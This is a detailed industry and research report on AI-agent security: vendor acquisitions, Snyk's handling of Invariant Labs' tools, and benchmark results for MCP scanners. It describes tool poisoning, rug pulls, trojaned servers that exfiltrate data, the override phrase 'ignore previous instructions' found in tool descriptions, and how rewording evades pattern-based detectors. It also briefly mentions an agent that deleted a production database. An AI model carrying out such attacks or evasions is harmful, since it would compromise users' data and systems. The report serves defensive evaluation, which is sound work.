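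Cisco bought Astrix, Check Point bought Cyata and the password-manager company 1Password bought Apono for similar reasons, the KuppingerCole analyst Jonathan Care said in an interview for *Several AI security market categories are headed for bigger platforms* (Zorz, 2026). The largest purchase of this kind was the data security company Cyera's purchase of Oasis Security. Software Strategies Blog reports that Cyera paid $1 billion and closed the deal on 3 September.

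Other buyers combined protection for agents with more general AI security:

- F5 bought SurePath AI in June 2026 and launched its AI Security Platform, a product line for discovering, testing and protecting a company's AI systems, as Security World Market's *F5 acquires SurePath AI and launches AI Security Platform* reports.
- Anaconda, which distributes software for Python programmers, bought Enkrypt AI in August to add security, governance and compliance features, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Anaconda Acquires Enkrypt AI to Expand AI Security and Governance Platform* (2026).
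- Fortinet, a maker of firewalls, bought Virtue AI the same month for automated testing, protection of running AI systems and safeguards for autonomous ones, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Fortinet Acquires Virtue AI to Expand AI Runtime Security* (2026).

*Cybersecurity M&A Roundup* (Kovacs, 2026) counted 37 cybersecurity deals of all kinds in October. On 3 November, CrowdStrike announced that it would buy Fiddler AI and Dreadnode. The Wall Street Journal put the combined price at $495 million, about four-fifths of it for Fiddler, according to *CrowdStrike to acquire cybersecurity startups Fiddler AI, Dreadnode for reported $495M* (Deutscher, 2026).

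Fiddler's software tests agents before a company deploys them and helps developers find the step where an agent went wrong. Dreadnode runs simulated attacks and looks for weaknesses in the MCP servers that an agent uses. CrowdStrike planned to add Dreadnode's technology to Falcon Guardian, its product for finding and checking a company's agents. CrowdStrike also gave Falcon Guardian an "AI Kill Switch" that lets an administrator shut down an agent, cut off its network access and stop it from restarting. The purchase still included a filter, because Fiddler also sells models that block malicious prompts and harmful output.

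F5 announced the largest of its three purchases on 3 December 2026, agreeing to pay about $700 million for Zenity, almost four times what it had paid for CalypsoAI 15 months earlier. It expects to close the deal between January and March 2027. Zenity's software records what each agent is for and what it can reach, then checks its actions against the customer's rules. F5's chief product officer, Kunal Anand, gave the example of an indirect prompt injection in a calendar invitation, where each step the agent takes is permitted. "Inspecting traffic is necessary but no longer sufficient," he wrote, as quoted in *F5 to buy AI agent security firm Zenity for about $700 million* (Otto, 2026).

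F5 was selling traffic inspection when Anand wrote this, and the statement also helped justify a large purchase. But other buyers had reached the same conclusion. Five of the seven companies in the table of earlier deals bought again in 2026: Cisco, Palo Alto Networks, F5, CrowdStrike and Check Point. All five bought at least one company that worked on the identity, behaviour or traffic of agents. They would have had less reason to spend hundreds of millions more if the filters they already owned had covered agents well.

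### New companies and their funding

Some newer companies have sold protection for agents from the start. AIR Security launched publicly on 3 September 2026 with $50 million in funding. Townsend (2026), in *AI Agent Firewall Startup AIR Security Emerges From Stealth With $50 Million*, describes the company's product as a firewall that checks plugins, MCP servers and agent skills for malicious instructions, excessive permissions and software supply chain risks. Agent skills are packages of instructions that an agent loads to perform a kind of task.

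Rein Security raised $25 million on 8 October, bringing its total to $35 million. Its software runs alongside an agent, monitors everything from the user's prompts to database access, and builds a profile of the agent's normal behaviour. Its chief executive, Matan Bar-Efrat, told Wheatley (2026), in *Rein Security raises $25M to rein in insecure AI agents*, that the main danger is the actions agents take, often on instructions from other systems rather than from people. Zenity had raised much more before its sale, including a $125 million round from investors such as SoftBank, according to Intel Capital's *Zenity Raises $125 Million*.

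Companies that focus on MCP have attracted far less money. Software Strategies Blog found about $40 million of disclosed funding for four of them by March 2026. That figure overstates investment in MCP because it includes $13.5 million that Operant AI raised in September 2024, two months before Anthropic released the protocol. Runlayer, which sells an MCP gateway, raised the largest later round, $30 million in June 2026.

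Larger funding totals for "agentic AI security" can mislead. The same blog reports $3.6 billion for ten start-ups, but roughly three-quarters of it went to Cyera and Saviynt, which sell data security and identity management. Several others, including 7AI and Dropzone AI, sell agents that do security work rather than products that protect agents. Only four of the ten are listed as focusing on security for AI systems, agents or MCP: Noma Security, WitnessAI, Runlayer and Helmet Security. Together they had raised about $240 million, or 7% of the total. These figures are rough, since the blog compiles them from several databases and misdates F5's purchase of CalypsoAI by four months.

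### Explanations for the speed of the shift

The vendors' explanation is that their customers were deploying agents. Use of MCP grew quickly, but most of the download growth that Soria Parra and Delimarsky reported came after November 2025, when the buyers had already announced their purchases of filter companies. Early sales were also modest. F5 expected no material revenue from CalypsoAI. Palo Alto Networks' chief executive, Nikesh Arora, credited Protect AI with encouraging conversations about AI security, according to CRN's *Palo Alto Networks Q4 2025 Earnings*, which is evidence of interest, not sales. In 2025 the buyers were therefore mostly preparing for demand they expected.

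The acquired companies' revenue is still small compared with their prices. F5 is paying $700 million for Zenity and expects it to contribute $20 million in revenue in the financial year ending in September 2027 (Deutscher, 2026, *F5 to acquire AI agent security specialist Zenity for $700M*). F5 will own Zenity for at least half of that year, so it is paying at least 17 times Zenity's annualized revenue, mainly for expected growth.

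Such prices gave investors a strong reason to fund the category. Pangea had raised about $27 million and Lakera about $31 million, and each sold for nearly ten times as much. Entro sold for about eight times the $24 million it had raised. Zenity's price was $200 million above its last valuation. Care told Zorz that investors look for AI companies because they expect to be able to sell them, and that funding is going into fewer, larger rounds. He advised founders against adding "AI" to a presentation just to get a meeting.

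Competition between the buyers may have mattered as much as their customers' needs. Forrester wrote that the large vendors wanted skilled staff and finished products quickly, and above all did not want to be the only major company without an AI security story. This would help explain why four deals came in one month. The sellers also had reasons to accept early offers. Forrester cited pressure on customers' security budgets and the difficulty small companies have in meeting different countries' rules on where data and staff must be located.

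Large firms already bundled security products routinely. In its quarterly report for October 2025, Palo Alto Networks described replacing customers' separate security products with its own platforms as a key part of its strategy. It had made similar purchases before AI security became popular. According to SecurityWeek, in 2023 it paid $625 million for Talon, which made a secure web browser, and $400 million for Dig Security, which protected data in the cloud. A prompt filter fits this strategy because a firewall or browser product already handles the traffic that the filter has to inspect.

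Care expects this to continue. He told Zorz that standalone prompt injection detection is "on borrowed time" and will become a feature of gateways and of model developers' protections. He expects the surviving products to be those that control, at runtime, what an agent may do and on whose behalf. This is one analyst's forecast, but the purchases of Portkey and Zenity fit it.

Bundling explains the 2025 deals better than demand for agent security does. The buyers had platforms to fill, and they mostly bought existing kinds of products that they could add to them. But bundling does not explain why so many of them bought again within about a year. The growing use of agents is a better explanation, and F5 has accepted a financial cost to prepare for it. F5 is borrowing up to $500 million to buy Zenity, has cut its forecast of earnings per share for the year by 4.1%, and does not expect its profit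 margins to start growing again until its 2029 financial year.

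## Snyk's purchase of Invariant Labs and what became of its tools

Most of the AI security companies that larger security firms bought in 2025 had started with prompt filters or with software for controlling how employees use AI. Invariant Labs, a small Swiss company, had instead built its tools for agents. Its buyer, Snyk, mainly sold software that looks for vulnerabilities in other software.

### A research group from ETH Zurich

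Invariant Labs spun out of the Swiss university ETH Zurich in 2024, according to SiliconANGLE's *Snyk acquires Invariant Labs to expand AI agent security capabilities* (2025). When it announced the purchase, Snyk (2025) named four of Invariant's leaders: chief executive and co-founder Marc Fischer, Luca Beurer-Kellner, and professors Martin Vechev and Florian Tramèr.

Some of the group's earlier research was about controlling what a language model can write. Snyk Labs (2025), Snyk's research arm, describes LMQL, a programming language in which a developer sets conditions for a model's output. While the model is writing, the software allows only tokens that meet them. This is stricter than having a classifier judge the finished text, but it works only for properties that ordinary code can check, such as the format of an answer.

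The group also worked on AgentDojo, a set of tasks and attacks for measuring how well agents resist prompt injection. AgentDojo won first prize in the SafeBench competition. In 2025 Invariant published its tool poisoning, WhatsApp and GitHub demonstrations. Snyk credits Invariant with coining the terms "tool poisoning" and "MCP rug pull".

### The four tools in June 2025

Invariant had released four tools by the time of the sale:

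- Explorer displayed traces, the step-by-step logs of what an agent did. A trace can run to thousands of lines, and Invariant Labs built Explorer to help developers find the step where something went wrong. SiliconANGLE called it the company's main offering.
- Gateway was a proxy, a program that passes traffic between an agent and the company that provides its model. Developers could connect it by changing one web address, according to Invariant Labs' *Invariant Gateway*, and it recorded the agent's activity in Explorer. Companies could also run it on their own machines to keep sensitive data confidential, as Sarkar, Wei and Beurer-Kellner explained in *Announcing Invariant Gateway*.
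- Guardrails checked an agent's activity against rules, which Gateway could enforce. The example in Invariant Labs' *invariant ai* is a rule against sending an email after reading a website. Guardrails also came with detectors for prompt injection, personal data, passwords and harmful content.
- MCP-scan checked the MCP servers installed on a computer for poisoned tool descriptions, rug pulls and attempts by one server to interfere with another. It could also keep a list of approved tools.

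Gateway collected traffic from running agents, Guardrails checked it and Explorer displayed it. MCP-scan could find a problem before the agent did any work.

### The terms and aims of the deal

Snyk's products find vulnerabilities in a company's own code, open-source packages, containers and cloud configuration files, according to CRN's *Snyk Strengthens Its Hand Against Emerging AI Threats With Acquisition*. On 28 May 2025, four weeks before it announced the purchase, Snyk launched its AI Trust Platform to secure software development that involves AI.

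Invariant was Snyk's twelfth acquisition, according to IT Brief New Zealand's *Snyk acquires Invariant Labs to boost AI-native app security*. Snyk had earlier bought DeepCode, another ETH Zurich spin-off, whose team's work became the core of Snyk's code analysis product.

On 24 June 2025, Snyk announced that Invariant's technology would become part of the AI Trust Platform and that Invariant's researchers would strengthen Snyk Labs. Customers would then be able to address ordinary software vulnerabilities and threats to agents on one platform. Snyk did not disclose the price, give a timetable for adding the tools to its platform, or explain what would happen to their open-source versions.

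Fischer said that Invariant was "excited to join the Snyk team", but Snyk did not say which of the four leaders would take jobs there. It named none of them in its main product announcements of October 2025 and March, June and August 2026. Such announcements usually quote senior executives and customers, so this doesn't show that the four left.

Snyk Labs cited the GitHub demonstration as proof of Invariant's expertise but described it wrongly, saying that attackers could use weaknesses in GitHub's MCP server "to execute malicious code". The demonstration relied on GitHub's ordinary tools and ran no malicious code.

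### MCP-scan becomes Agent Scan

MCP-scan is the only one of the four tools with a clear successor, Snyk Agent Scan. Ecosyste.ms, a site that tracks open-source software, lists Agent Scan's code repository as created on 7 April 2025, 11 weeks before the purchase, so Snyk evidently renamed the existing project. The program still stores its results under the old name, `.mcp-scan`.

The code was still in Invariant Labs' GitHub account in early November 2025, when 1,235 users had starred (bookmarked) it. By late August 2026, it was in Snyk's account and had 2,958 stars. Snyk had updated it that week.

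Agent Scan covers more than MCP-scan did. It looks for the settings of 13 agents, including Claude Code, Cursor and Codex, and checks their agent skills as well as their MCP servers. Snyk also offers companies a background mode that scans employees' machines at regular intervals and sends the results to a central account.

Agent Scan may also have lost a function. According to its one-line GitHub description in November 2025, MCP-scan could "constrain, log and scan" MCP connections. Agent Scan's instructions list commands only for scanning servers and displaying their tool descriptions. Snyk sells control over running agents as part of other products.

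The code is still open under the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows anyone to copy, change and sell it. But the program needs a Snyk account, and it sends skills, tool names and tool descriptions to Snyk for part of the analysis. Copies of the code do not include the part that runs on Snyk's servers. Snyk does not accept outside contributions to the code. It also blocks accounts that use the standard service for large-scale scanning, which makes independent testing harder because researchers who want to scan thousands of servers have to ask Snyk first.

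### Guardrails, Gateway and Explorer

The Guardrails code is also still open under Apache 2.0, but it shows few signs of recent work. MeshKore's *invariant*, an entry in a software directory, dates the last activity to 12 January 2026. SourcePulse's *invariant*, another directory entry, lists no proposed code changes in the previous 30 days and rates the maintainers' responsiveness as "Inactive". These are automatic summaries, and a finished program may need few changes. But a prompt-injection detector becomes less useful if nobody updates it as attackers change their methods.

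Less information is available about the other two tools, Explorer and Gateway. Invariant's GitHub account listed Explorer as last updated on 20 October 2025, four months after the sale. Gateway is still available from PyPI, the public library of Python packages. Snyk did not list Guardrails, Gateway or Explorer as products in any of its main announcements from October 2025 onwards.

Snyk sells products that do some of the same work as Invariant's Guardrails. Agent Guard, which Snyk announced in March 2026, blocks destructive commands and controls how coding agents operate. Snyk has not linked it to Guardrails in its announcements, so Agent Guard may use Invariant's code, Invariant's ideas or neither.

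Snyk has moved away from Gateway's design for controlling coding agents, which required all of an agent's traffic to pass through a proxy. Snyk's newer product uses hooks, small programs that run on the developer's machine at set points, such as just before the agent calls a tool. Snyk advertises having no proxy as an advantage. Hooks don't require a company to reroute its traffic, but they work only with agents that support them and on machines where the company has installed them.

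### Previews and finished products

Snyk released its agent products in stages over about a year. Many started as previews, which are early test versions. A private preview is open only to selected customers. A product is generally available once the company considers it finished and sells it normally.

| Date | Product | Purpose | Status at that date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 October 2025 | Evo | Coordinates several security agents, including one that monitors MCP servers | Experimental preview |
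| 23 March 2026 | Evo AI-SPM (AI security posture management) | Lists the AI components in a company's software and applies its policies to them | Generally available |
| 23 March 2026 | Agent Scan | Checks MCP servers and agent skills | Open preview |
| 23 March 2026 | Agent Guard | Stops destructive commands by coding agents | Private preview |
| 29 June 2026 | Evo Agentic Development Security (ADS) | Checks the tools that coding agents use, what the agents do and the code they write | Generally available, except control of behaviour (open preview) |
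| 4 August 2026 | Evo Continuous Offensive Security | Runs simulated attacks on applications and agents | Generally available |
| By 9 November 2026 | MCP Governance, part of Evo ADS | Blocks calls to risky MCP servers that the company has not approved | Generally available |

When it launched Evo, Snyk (2025) wrote that its MCP Scan Agent drew on "Snyk's pioneering MCP research". Much of that research presumably came from Invariant, which the announcement did not mention. Snyk's customers could use MCP-scan itself as a separate experimental preview.

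In March 2026, Snyk (2026) grouped its products under the name Agent Security. Agent Scan covered the tools an agent uses, Agent Guard its actions, and Snyk Studio the code it writes. Snyk Studio was the most established, with more than 300 large customers, and the closest to Snyk's original business. TechSpective (2026), reporting on a conversation with Snyk's Manoj Nair, gave a reason for selling the three together. Agent-written code can look fine and still be hard to audit, so a reviewer also needs to know which skills and MCP servers the agent had access to.

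The June announcement made Evo ADS look more complete than it was. Snyk (2026) announced that Evo ADS would be generally available from 29 June and would block destructive actions before they ran. But *Announcing Agentic Development Security (ADS)* (2026), a Snyk blog post published the same day, stated that control of agents' behaviour was still in open preview. This control was meant to prevent incidents like the one described in the post, in which an agent with the wrong credentials deleted a production database and its backups in under ten seconds.

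In August, Snyk made Agent Red Teaming generally available as part of Continuous Offensive Security (Snyk, 2026). The tool, which had been in open preview since March, tests running agents with simulated prompt injection, tool misuse and data theft. The rest of Continuous Offensive Security searches for weaknesses in applications of any kind, including those without agents.

### MCP Governance in November 2026

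Snyk's product page, *Secure how software is built in the age of AI agents*, lists MCP Governance as "live today". A Snyk guide dated 9 November 2026, reproduced in the job site Simplify's profile *Snyk*, describes it as generally available and explains how to use it.

A customer first installs software on developers' machines to list the MCP servers their agents connect to. Snyk gives each server a risk score from 0 to 1,000, based on its behaviour (including the instructions in its tool descriptions), the reputation of its web addresses and the identity of its maintainers. If a local server's source code is available, Snyk also considers the code, its upkeep and the packages it depends on. The customer then decides which servers to approve. Snyk recommends spending a week or two observing what a policy would block before enforcing it.

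Snyk's ready-made blocking policy stops a call only if the server is unapproved and has a score of at least 500, which counts as high or critical. This causes less disruption than blocking every unapproved server, but it would still allow calls to unapproved servers that score below 500 or have no score. Snyk gives no score to servers it can't confidently identify, which make up fewer than 20% of the total, and advises customers to include them in their own review process.

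The other gap is that the ready-made policy will not block a dangerous server that has already been approved until someone withdraws the approval. Snyk gives the example of an approved server with a score of 931. In 8 of the 12 instances Snyk examined, the server's tool descriptions contained the phrase "ignore previous instructions". The score can alert customers to the problem, and they can write stricter policies of their own.

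MCP Governance controls which servers an agent may use. It would not have stopped the leak in Invariant's GitHub demonstration if the company using the agent had approved GitHub's official server. Snyk planned to extend the same method to agent skills, access to sensitive data, exposed passwords and protection against prompt injection by the end of 2026. Invariant's Guardrails already had a prompt injection detector and rules about sequences of tool calls in June 2025. More than 16 months after buying Invariant, Snyk still listed prompt injection protection as a future feature of this part of Evo ADS.

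### Snyk's survey and sales figures

Snyk's June announcement used anonymised data from its scans of nearly 9,700 developer environments. More than half of developers had MCP servers installed, and Snyk counted 4,524 different servers. The top 1% of installations had 13 or more servers on each machine, and a few environments had more than 80 running at once.

One in 12 developers with MCP servers, or about 400 people in the sample, had at least one finding that Snyk rated high or critical. A finding means that Snyk's software flagged something as risky, not that anyone had attacked the developer. Snyk did not publish a false-positive rate with the figure. The data come from machines that ran Snyk's software, and those machines may differ from those of developers in general.

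A separate analysis of early customers found that nearly one in four developers had installed agent skills, with an average of 18 each. More than one in ten skills referred to outside software or to instructions stored elsewhere. Those instructions can change after a developer has checked the skill, which is the same weakness that a rug pull exploits.

Snyk's figures are not always consistent. In its June announcement, Snyk reported that 43% of developers run two or more AI coding tools simultaneously, but in a blog post published the same day, it reported that 80% run two or more. The word "simultaneously" may account for the difference, but Snyk did not explain it.

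The sales figures also come mostly from Snyk. Simplify reports Snyk's claim that Evo accounts for 60% of new deal volume. This suggests that customers want the products, but it doesn't show how well they stop attacks. The figure covers all of Evo, so it doesn't show how many customers bought protection for agents' tools. It also doesn't imply that Snyk gained many new customers. Snyk reported more than 4,500 customers in June 2025 and more than 4,800 in both March and August 2026.

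Snyk had a strong financial reason to promote a new product line. According to Simplify, Snyk had an operating loss of $202.7 million on revenue of $309.2 million in 2025, and it cut 203 jobs in June 2026.

In November 2026, the research firm Forrester named Snyk a leader in "agentic development security". According to Snyk's summary, it received the highest score for strategy. Among its current features, it got the maximum marks for guardrails for AI coding, automatic code repair, developer experience, and "AI dynamic testing", which finds flaws in software and confirms them with working attacks. None of these criteria is specifically about checking MCP servers, although Forrester praised Snyk's guardrails for blocking risky actions by agents.

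### How this case differs from a renamed filter

Invariant built its tools for agents rather than relabeling a chatbot filter. Explorer recorded tool calls, MCP-scan scanned tool descriptions before an agent acted on them, and Guardrails could check a tool call against earlier ones. A filter that scores each prompt separately can't apply a rule such as "no email after reading a website", because neither step is suspicious on its own.

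Invariant's tools still used methods from prompt filtering. Guardrails' detectors looked for prompt injection, personal data and passwords, much as prompt filters did. MCP-scan also searched text for malicious instructions, though in a place most filters did not check. Invariant's main advance was to combine such detection with information about which tools an agent had and what it had already done.

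Snyk made the most visible use of MCP-scan, the tool that best suited its existing business. An MCP server is similar to an open-source package in that a developer installs code written by a stranger, and a later version may be harmful. Snyk's business already included checking packages, so MCP-scan was a natural addition. Snyk had less experience with tools for controlling running agents, and it took much longer to release its own.

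Snyk did some renaming, mainly of its older work on code. In June 2025 the company called itself "the leader in secure AI software development", and by October it called itself "the AI security company". One of the three parts of Evo ADS checks agent-written code for vulnerabilities, leaked passwords and unsafe packages. These checks are useful because agents write a lot of code, but they extend what Snyk sold before it bought Invariant and do not protect an agent from a poisoned tool description or a malicious MCP server.

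## Scanners that check tools before an agent uses them

Snyk Agent Scan, the successor to MCP-scan, checks MCP servers and agent skills before an agent uses them. Cisco's MCP Scanner also checks MCP servers. Both tools are open source and focus mainly on the text that servers send to the model, so they are better suited to finding poisoned descriptions than harmful code.

### A scan from start to finish

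A scanner first has to find the servers that the user's agents connect to. Agent Scan looks where well-known agents keep their settings and reads each server's start-up command or web address. It misses servers whose settings are stored elsewhere. According to Snyk's instructions from November 2026, it finds servers that a user added to Claude Desktop, but not those that come with Claude Desktop's extensions. The documentation for Cisco's *MCP Scanner* describes a similar search, and users can also direct the scanner to a single server.

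The scanner then gets the tool descriptions, normally from a running server. It starts each local server with the command in the settings file, connects as a host would, and requests the list of tools. A malicious start-up command therefore runs during the scan. Snyk warns users about this and recommends scanning unfamiliar servers in a sandbox. Agent Scan also shows the exact command and asks for consent before starting a server, so the user has to recognise a dangerous command without the scanner's help.

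When a company scans its employees' machines in the background, nobody is present to give consent. Agent Scan then contacts remote servers automatically but starts local ones only if the company has allowed it, so by default it can't retrieve the descriptions of local tools. Cisco's program can read a saved copy of a server's tool list instead of starting the server, but someone has to produce that copy first.

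Next, the scanner tests the descriptions. Cisco offers three methods, which customers can combine:

- Pattern rules written for YARA, a program that malware analysts use to search files for known text or code.
- A language model that reads the description and judges whether it is malicious.
- Cisco's commercial AI Defense service, which analyses the text on Cisco's servers.

Agent Scan runs some checks on the user's machine and others on Snyk's servers. Invariant Labs' *Issue Code Reference* lists what MCP-scan looked for. It reported an error if a tool's description contained a prompt injection, referred to a tool on another server, or gave the agent instructions that interfered with its work. It gave only a warning for words common in attacks, such as "ignore", "crucial" and "important". Newer versions of Agent Scan report scored risks instead of these codes.

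MCP-scan also looked for dangerous combinations of harmless tools, which Invariant called toxic flows. One type combines untrusted content, private data and a way to send that data out, which are the three conditions in Willison's test for data theft. The other type needs only untrusted content and a tool that can do permanent damage, such as deleting files or sending money. A prompt filter can't make this check because the check depends on which tools the agent has, not on malicious text. But many useful agents have such combinations, so the findings are often risks that customers have already accepted.

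### Poisoned descriptions and changed ones

Scanning descriptions can catch attacks like Invariant's `add` tool. The word list would flag "important" in the tool's description, and a classifier or language model could recognise that an arithmetic tool has no reason to mention the user's SSH key. If the user scans the server before connecting an agent to it, this can happen before the description reaches the agent's model.

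Tool shadowing is harder to find because the malicious description may look like a note about how to use another tool. To detect it, a scanner must track which server each tool comes from. MCP-scan treated any reference to another server's tool as suspicious, on the principle that each server should be self-contained.

To detect rug pulls, MCP-scan compared the fingerprint (hash) of each tool's description with the one it had stored earlier and warned the user of any change. This check, which Rostamzadeh and colleagues call tool pinning, would catch the change in Invariant's WhatsApp demonstration. Cisco's launch announcement for MCP Scanner lists rug pulls among the risks to customers, but the scanner's documented features do not include a comparison with an earlier scan.

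A fingerprint changes whenever the text does, even if the new text is harmless. Honest developers also rewrite descriptions, and users who see many such warnings may start to approve them without reading. The scanner also compares fingerprints only when it runs, so a server can change its description between scans.

More seriously, the fingerprint does not cover a tool's code, so it would miss a change like the one in `postmark-mcp` if the description stayed the same. For *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security*, King, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wrote 82 malicious modifications to real MCP servers, and 52 of them left the tool list byte-for-byte identical to the original.

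### What leaves the user's machine

Agent Scan sends Snyk details of the user's agents and the settings of their MCP servers, as well as skills, tool names and tool descriptions. Snyk says the program removes passwords and other secrets first, and that it does not store or log the contents and results of the agent's tool calls. Snyk's download page for one version also describes a persistent anonymous ID that users could turn off, which was attached to each user's scans.

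Descriptions of public tools are not sensitive, but those of a company's own tools and skills may reveal how its internal systems work. Cisco's pattern rules run locally and need no account. Adding a language model from an outside provider sends the descriptions to that provider, and using AI Defense sends them to Cisco. Customers who want to keep everything on their own machines can use the pattern rules alone, but these performed poorly when King and colleagues tested them.

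### Tests on malicious servers and poisoned descriptions

For *When MCP Servers Attack* (2025), Zhao and colleagues wrote a program that assembles malicious servers from ready-made parts. They used it to make 120 servers, ten for each of their 12 types of attack, and scanned them with MCP-scan and Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard. A detection counted only if the scanner identified the attack itself, not an unrelated weakness.

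MCP-scan flagged four of the 120 servers, all of which had poisoned tool descriptions. It caught so few partly because it examined tool descriptions and the flow of information between tools but largely ignored the rest of each server. But it also missed at least six of the ten servers built specifically to test poisoned tool descriptions.

AI-Infra-Guard uses a language model to read a server's settings and source code, and it found at least 63 of the 120 servers. It caught all ten servers with harmful start-up code, eight of the ten with dangerous launch settings and seven of the ten with harmful tool code. It was weaker on misleading text, catching four of the ten servers with poisoned tool descriptions and two of the ten with malicious tool results. MCP-scan did no better than AI-Infra-Guard on poisoned descriptions.

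Each AI-Infra-Guard scan cost about $0.50 and took around ten minutes, and the results could vary between runs. At that price, scanning all 4,524 servers that Snyk counted on developers' machines would cost about $2,300. A large company could afford that, but it would have to scan each server again after every update. The researchers used GPT-4o, which is now an old model. They tested no harmless servers, so they didn't measure how often the scanner raises false alarms.

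King and colleagues, from the University of Georgia and Amazon Web Services, tested Cisco's scanner using only its pattern rules. They ran an agent with modified versions of 31 real MCP servers and recorded 731 sessions in which an attack took effect. The scanner had flagged the server in 116 of these, or 15.9%.

Many of the misses occurred because the tool lists were unchanged, and others because of how the instructions were worded. Cisco's rule for coercive instructions looked for particular phrases, such as "tool will not work unless" and "sidenote required". The second phrase appears to come from the `sidenote` argument in Invariant's `add` demonstration. The rule missed an instruction from King and colleagues that said compliance rules required the agent to read the SSH key first. An attacker can reword an instruction like this in a minute. Cisco's language model and its AI Defense service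 might have recognised the new wording, but this test did not include them.

Other scanners have done better on poisoned descriptions. *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (2026) tested a research scanner, mcp-sec-audit, on 491 samples from the MCPTox collection of poisoned tools. The scanner detected 367 (74.7%). It looks for prompt injection and for signs of what a tool can do, such as writing files. Many legitimate tools also write files, so the detection rate is hard to interpret without a false-positive rate.

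*Machine Learning-Based Detection of MCP Attacks* (2026) compared several models trained to classify tool descriptions. BERT, a language model often used for classifying text, and a simpler statistical classifier both separated malicious descriptions from harmless ones well. No single feature of the text identified an attack, and the models had to use the context, which is a good reason to prefer a trained classifier to a list of suspicious words. Prompt filters already used trained classifiers, so the most promising way to scan tool descriptions is to apply the same method to a new source of text.

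### Hidden code and network traffic

The December 2026 version of *ShieldNet* contains the largest test of scanners on tool trojans. Yuan and colleagues started with 139 real MCP servers and 29 attacks that produce network traffic, such as copying files to cloud storage or searching the local network for other machines. An AI coding agent inserted the attacks into the tools' code but left the names, descriptions and normal results unchanged. The researchers then ran each tool and kept it only if they could confirm the attack in the captured traffic. In one example, a tool returned the correct time while it copied the settings of other devices on the network.

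ShieldNet, the team's detector, ignores tool descriptions and monitors network traffic while the tools run. A proxy on the user's machine intercepts and decrypts web traffic. Another program turns the raw data into a list of events, such as a domain lookup or a request to an address. A small language model trained on such lists then labels each list as harmless or as a particular attack.

The researchers trained it on 30 servers and tested it on the other 109. They compared the detectors on the same 992 harmless and 18,945 malicious cases. The table shows some of the results:

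| Detector | What it examines | Harmless tools flagged | F1 | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snyk Agent Scan | Tool metadata | 4.5% | 0.028 | 0.485 |
| Cisco MCP Scanner | Tool metadata | 0.9% | 0.026 | 0.502 |
| Safe-NID | Network traffic | 100% | 0.974 | 0.500 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Network traffic | 28.4% | 0.886 | 0.762 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Network traffic | 26.5% | 0.897 | 0.780 |
| ShieldNet | Network traffic | 2.2% | 0.998 | 0.987 |

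F1 combines precision, the share of a detector's alarms that are correct, and recall, the share of malicious tools that it flags. It equals 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), so it is close to zero if either measure is close to zero and reaches 1 only if both are perfect.

F1 can mislead when most of the test cases are malicious, as about 95% were here. Safe-NID, a research system for detecting network intrusions, flagged every tool, so its recall was 1 and its precision about 0.95. That gives it an F1 of 0.974, although a detector that flags everything is useless in practice. Balanced accuracy corrects for this by averaging the share of malicious tools that a detector flags and the share of harmless tools that it passes. A detector that flags everything or nothing scores 0.5.

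Judging from the published figures, Agent Scan flagged about 1.4% of the trojans and Cisco's scanner about 1.3%. Agent Scan raised alarms more often for harmless tools than for malicious ones. This is partly because it returned no valid result in 7.3% of cases. The researchers counted these as "harmless" because a crashed scan does not stop the agent from using the tool.

The scanners scored low because of how the test was designed. A program that reads only descriptions can't distinguish a trojan from the original if their descriptions are identical, so it must have flagged any trojans for some other reason. The test confirms that description scanners do not protect against this attack, but it doesn't measure how well they find poisoned descriptions.

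The test behind ShieldNet's score was also limited. Every attack in it produced network traffic, and every trojan attacked each time the agent called the tool. Yuan and colleagues did not test tools that delete local files, wait before attacking or run on someone else's computer. ShieldNet had trained on 26 of the 29 attacks, though on different servers. It also did well on the three it had not seen, with F1 scores of 0.949 to 0.982. Two of the paper's eight authors list an affiliation with Virtue AI, the AI security company that Fortinet bought in August 2026, so they may have an interest in showing that existing scanners fall short.

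Monitoring traffic also has drawbacks. ShieldNet has to decrypt the agent's web traffic, because without decryption it flagged 89.7% of harmless tools. In live use, it raised an alarm an average of 5.8 seconds after an attack had finished, by which time stolen data may already have left the machine. Checking shorter stretches of traffic cut the delay to 0.4 seconds but raised the false-positive rate from 2.9% to 16.5%.

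King and colleagues monitored a wider range of activity by recording system calls, the requests that programs make to the operating system to open files, start other programs or use the network. Their best detector in this comparison caught 602 of the 615 attacks that Cisco's pattern rules had missed. Like ShieldNet, it was trained on examples of agent activity.

That training seems essential. King and colleagues also tested the standard rules of Falco, a widely used program that monitors system calls, and at least one rule raised an alarm in every session, harmless or malicious. Falco's rules were written for web servers and similar systems, which rarely start a command shell or write a hidden temporary file, but coding agents routinely do both. In the *ShieldNet* test, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 similarly often mistook routine messages between machines for an attacker searching the network.

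### Comparing a tool's code with its description

Neither Snyk nor Cisco appears to have published a reply to these tests, but Cisco has added a feature that addresses the same weakness. Its "behavioral code scanning" traces data through a server's source code, including across files. A language model then compares what the code does with the tool's documentation. Cisco gives the example of a tool that is described as validating email addresses but sends the user's address book to an outside server.

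Cisco says this scan would have caught an email tool that secretly copied messages to an outsider, an apparent reference to `postmark-mcp`. This is plausible because the extra recipient was visible in the code and unnecessary for the tool's stated purpose. But Cisco's announcement gives no detection or false-positive rates. Yuan and colleagues tested Cisco's scanner on tool metadata, so their result does not apply to the code scan.

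Code scanning needs the source code, which customers usually don't have for remote servers, and it has to support the language the server is written in. In a test of mcp-sec-audit on nine vulnerable servers, the part that reads code found both servers written in Python but none of the seven written in JavaScript. The part that runs the servers and observes their behaviour found all nine.

Even with complete source code, a scanner may miss weaknesses that appear only when an agent combines tools. *Agent Smith in Action* (Zha, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a server with one tool that writes files and another that runs commands but refuses dangerous ones. An attacker can use the first tool to put a forbidden command in a script and the second to run the script. Neither tool's code calls the other, so a conventional code scanner finds no connection between them.

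Zha and colleagues built SCAN-MCP, a scanner that looks for such combinations. It produced 27,123 reports on 10,121 servers, and 31% of the reports involved more than one tool. The team checked 150 reports by hand and confirmed 124. The confirmed reports described weaknesses that an outsider could exploit in honest servers, so the result doesn't show that SCAN-MCP would find deliberately hidden code.

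### The cost of false alarms

Malicious tools seem to be rare, which makes the false-positive rate especially important. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (2025) searched the public registry mcp.so for suspicious tool descriptions and found six. One told the model to call a tool named `mark_email_as_handled` after finishing its current task. The instruction could manipulate an agent, but it could also be ordinary advice for using an email system.

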